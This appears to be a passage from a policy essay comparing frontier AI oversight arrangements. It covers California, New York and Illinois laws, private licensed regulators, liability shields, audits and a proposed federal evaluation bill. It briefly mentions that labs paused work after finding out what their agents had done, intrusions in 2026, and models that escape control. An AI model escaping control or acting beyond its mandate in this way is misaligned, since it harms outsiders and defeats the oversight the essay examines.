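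Californians will learn little about the incidents that do qualify. Companies report them to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the reports are exempt from the public records law. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary without names. Because there are so few frontier developers, any summary detailed enough to be useful might reveal which companies were involved.

The penalties alone are too small to deter a profitable breach. For the smallest company that SB 53's penalty clause covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. To deter the $300 million breach when the state catches one in five such breaches, a court would have to find more than 1,500 violations. Developers with less revenue also have to report critical incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them, so a well-funded research institute could train a frontier model and face no fine under it.

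#### The audit that New York dropped and Illinois adopted

The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required a yearly independent audit of every large developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). By then she had agreed with legislators to amend it. Ha's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (2025) reports that she had asked to scale the bill back after the technology industry lobbied against it. She said she wanted changes because the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

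The final text, signed in March 2026, has no audit duty, as a comparison in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* shows. The companies therefore ended up with fewer duties, but this doesn't prove that lobbyists removed the audit, since Hochul may have wanted to match California's law.

Illinois then became the first state to require yearly outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, which must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. But the auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework, so a lab with a lax framework could pass easily, much as a chemical plant with modest goals could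 pass an audit of its management system.

### Private overseers with a public licence

A legislature can also leave the checking to private bodies that the government approves. In the regulatory markets proposed by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, every developer must choose a licensed private regulator but can switch to another. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) adapts their idea into a voluntary scheme. A private body would publish safety standards and audit each participating developer once a year. Developers that pass would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models.

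Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the source of the California bill according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). An early version of the bill had much in common with his proposal. Under that version, California's Attorney General would have designated private regulators for three years at a time, and courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 contains neither provision and doesn't require anyone to hire a verifier.

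#### Who licenses the overseer

Ball would give the job to a commission. Some members would serve because of their government posts, such as the director of the federal standards agency, while Congress and the president would appoint others, ideally from universities and research. The commission would judge applicants on technical competence and independence from industry. It would have no broad power to write rules, because Ball wants to limit political interference.

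Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency will designate the verifiers. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies before settling its criteria. These groups would be a small mixed alliance inside the state government, although the agency makes the decisions.

A draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Registration can require proof of competence or only paperwork. AB 1405, which requires auditors to disclose information and follow rules on independence, is closer to paperwork, while SB 813 asks for demonstrated expertise.

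#### Who pays it

SB 813 lets a verifier accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Hadfield and Clark expect developers to compare private regulators by cost and efficiency. Ball's outline has no rule on payment, but his private bodies would also compete on cost, which suggests that developers would pay them. Baker Botts' account of the Anthropic bill doesn't specify whether developers would pay.

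A ban on paying private regulators for favorable results doesn't stop a dissatisfied lab from switching regulators the next year. Suppose two regulators each have two labs as clients, and each lab pays $20 million a year. A regulator that fails one lab's model could lose half of its $40 million income to its only competitor. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that sold mortgage securities chose the agencies and paid for the ratings. Competition among regulators requires many customers, but there are only a handful of frontier developers.

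A government could charge all developers a levy and assign the evaluators itself, so that no developer could threaten to take its business to another evaluator. But this would end the competition that Hadfield, Clark and Ball count on to produce better methods at lower cost.

Auditors may also hope for a job at the company they audit. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred them from taking one for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit.

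#### How it loses its licence

California's agency has until January 2028 to write procedures for suspending or removing a verifier. It must consider conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and failures to follow proper standards. AB 1405 lets the agency remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Baker Botts doesn't mention how an evaluator could lose its registration under the Anthropic bill.

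Ball proposes a harsher sanction. If a private body negligently overlooks a developer's breaches, the commission can revoke the body's licence, and every developer it certified loses its protection from lawsuits. This is meant to stop labs from choosing the most lenient body. In an example with invented figures, a lenient body saves a lab $20 million a year, while losing the protection would cost the lab $500 million. The lab comes out ahead only if choosing the lenient body raises the yearly chance of revocation by less than four percentage points.

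Ball calls revoking an overseer's licence a blunt instrument and expects the commission to do it only for serious misconduct. The commission might hesitate even then. If half the industry had the same overseer, revoking its licence would expose several careful labs to lawsuits because of one careless lab. A lab that expects this hesitation can safely choose a lenient overseer. Alliance members hesitate to expel a large contributor for similar reasons.

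#### What the liability shield gives up

Ball argues that AI is a basic technology like the telephone, and nobody can sue a phone company because a fraudster used its lines. He adds that juries award very different sums for similar harms, and that only about half the money in American injury cases reaches the victims. Audits could prevent harm.

However, lawsuits are one of the few existing pressures on a lab to make its models hard to misuse. If the shield protected labs from these lawsuits, a person who lost their savings to a criminal using AI could sue only the criminal, who may have no money or be impossible to find. A yearly audit would have to be strict enough to replace the threat of such lawsuits, and Ball lets the private bodies decide how strict it is.

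Ball's shield wouldn't protect a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or one whose own model escaped during internal use and harmed outsiders. Labs could therefore still face claims over intrusions like those of 2026. Ball would also accept a weaker shield that applied only below a certain level of damage, such as $500 million.

California ended up offering much less. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This keeps victims' rights almost intact, but gives a lab little reason to volunteer for an audit that might go badly.

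Anthropic's draft would instead make regular reviews by evaluators compulsory for developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. An evaluator that found an imminent danger of a listed kind would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, which could ask a federal judge to halt the model. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI can't start a process like this.

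Under the bill, the government would have to show that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has done that much harm. But the bill would apply before the harm occurred, so its usefulness would depend on how much proof judges required.

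### The arrangements side by side

The table applies the five questions to each arrangement in its usual form and adds speed, expertise and reach across borders.

| | Single firm | Firms-only alliance | Mixed alliance | Supervised self-regulatory organisation | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is admitted, and by whom? | Only the firm itself | Firms the members accept | Firms and outside groups the members accept | Every firm in the trade, if a law requires it | Every firm above a legal threshold, willing or not |
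| Who votes? | Its board | Companies | Companies and outsiders | Industry and public governors, whom an agency can overrule | Legislators |
| Who pays? | The firm | Members | Members, often with foundations | Members, through compulsory fees | Taxpayers, sometimes with industry fees |
| What must be disclosed, and to whom? | What the firm chooses | What members agree, to one another | What members agree, to one another or an assessor | Whatever the body demands, to its staff | What the law lists, to officials and partly to the public |
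| What follows a breach? | Whatever its managers decide | Usually expulsion at most | Expulsion or loss of a label | A fine, suspension or expulsion | A fine or a court order |
| Speed | Days | Months or years | Months or years, longer if every group must agree | Months, since an agency approves the rules | Under a year to more than five |
| Expertise | Deepest on its own models | Deep, pooled from several labs | Broader, but outsiders may lack access to models | Can hire from industry | Often borrowed from industry |
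| Reach across borders | Wherever the firm operates | Any country whose firms join | Any country whose firms and groups join | One country, and foreign firms that trade there | The legislature's territory, and foreign firms that sell there |

An arrangement can do worse than its column suggests. For example, most statutes include a fine, but it has little effect until an enforcer brings a case. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November, so at least one of the enforcers is willing to sue a leading lab.

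#### Speed

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained its powers over general-purpose models more than five years later. The original proposal had no separate rules for such models, and legislators added them as the technology changed. OpenAI and Anthropic, by comparison, paused some of their work within days of discovering what their agents had done.

Alliances aren't always faster than legislatures, however, especially when their members are rivals with more to lose than legislators have. The Frontier Model Forum took 20 months from its launch to reach an agreement on sharing information. California introduced and passed SB 53 within a year, and the law took effect three months after the governor signed it.

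A voluntary arrangement can take effect sooner than a law. The signatories of the White House Accord have recently agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026, a year before Illinois begins to require them. But Illinois can fine a lab that has no auditor in 2028.

A statute can also become outdated. Ball points out that thresholds based on training compute missed some early reasoning models, which owed much of their ability to extra training after the main run. SB 53 partly solves this by counting the later training too. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them. An alliance could update a threshold at its next meeting, but it could also relax the threshold if its members found it inconvenient.

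#### Reach across borders

An AI lab in one country can affect people everywhere, but alliances and laws both have trouble governing labs across borders. An alliance could admit developers from any country, but the Frontier Model Forum has no Chinese member. The EU's AI Act covers foreign companies that sell in the EU, but a company could avoid it by staying out of that market of about 450 million people. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine consider the three American state laws a de facto national standard because frontier developers operate nationwide.

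*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes barring countries without a certified system for regulating frontier AI from importing advanced chips. Exporting governments could plausibly enforce this rule because many steps in making the chips each depend on one to three companies. An alliance of AI labs couldn't, since it doesn't control the chips. Ball objects that denying chips to China encourages it to make its own, and once it can, the threat no longer works. The chip rule might therefore work best for a few years, while a voluntary agreement could last longer but would cover only those who wanted it.

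### Does an alliance delay law or prepare it?

Companies have a reason to regulate themselves just enough to make a law seem unnecessary. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett set out this theory in 2000. They found that American companies cut toxic releases more where conservation groups had more members, which they took as a sign that regulation was likelier. This suggests that companies respond to the threat of a law, but it doesn't show that legislators would otherwise have passed one. The public may also gain if companies clean up without a long political fight.

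In AI, the best evidence that alliances can delay government action is that the White House reportedly asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards before the government went further. If the unnamed sources are right, officials treated the prospect of an alliance as a reason to wait, though the stalled plan for a federal watchdog might have failed anyway.

The states provide better evidence that voluntary rules prepare the way for law. In SB 53, the California legislature found that major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice" but that some companies' reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient. The bill made the practice compulsory. Legislators didn't have to invent a new kind of document, and labs that already published one would have struggled to argue that the requirement was impossible to meet. Leading companies had been signing joint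 safety pledges since July 2023, but three states still passed laws between September 2025 and July 2026.

A law based on voluntary rules can have the same faults as those rules. SB 53 lets labs define their own thresholds, as the Seoul commitments did. It also requires labs to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". A future standards authority run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could help write those practices, and so influence what the three firms' competitors have to explain to the state.

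A national law could still undo some of what the states have done. Donald Trump issued an executive order in 2025 aimed at limiting state AI regulation, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* reports. Anthropic's bill would override some state laws on disclosing risks, outside evaluation and reporting incidents. The bill could still improve on those laws, because a federal judge's power to halt a dangerous model matters more than a $3 million fine. But if Congress kept the override and weakened the evaluators, just as New York's legislature dropped its audit requirement, the companies would have fewer binding duties than they will have in Illinois in 2028.
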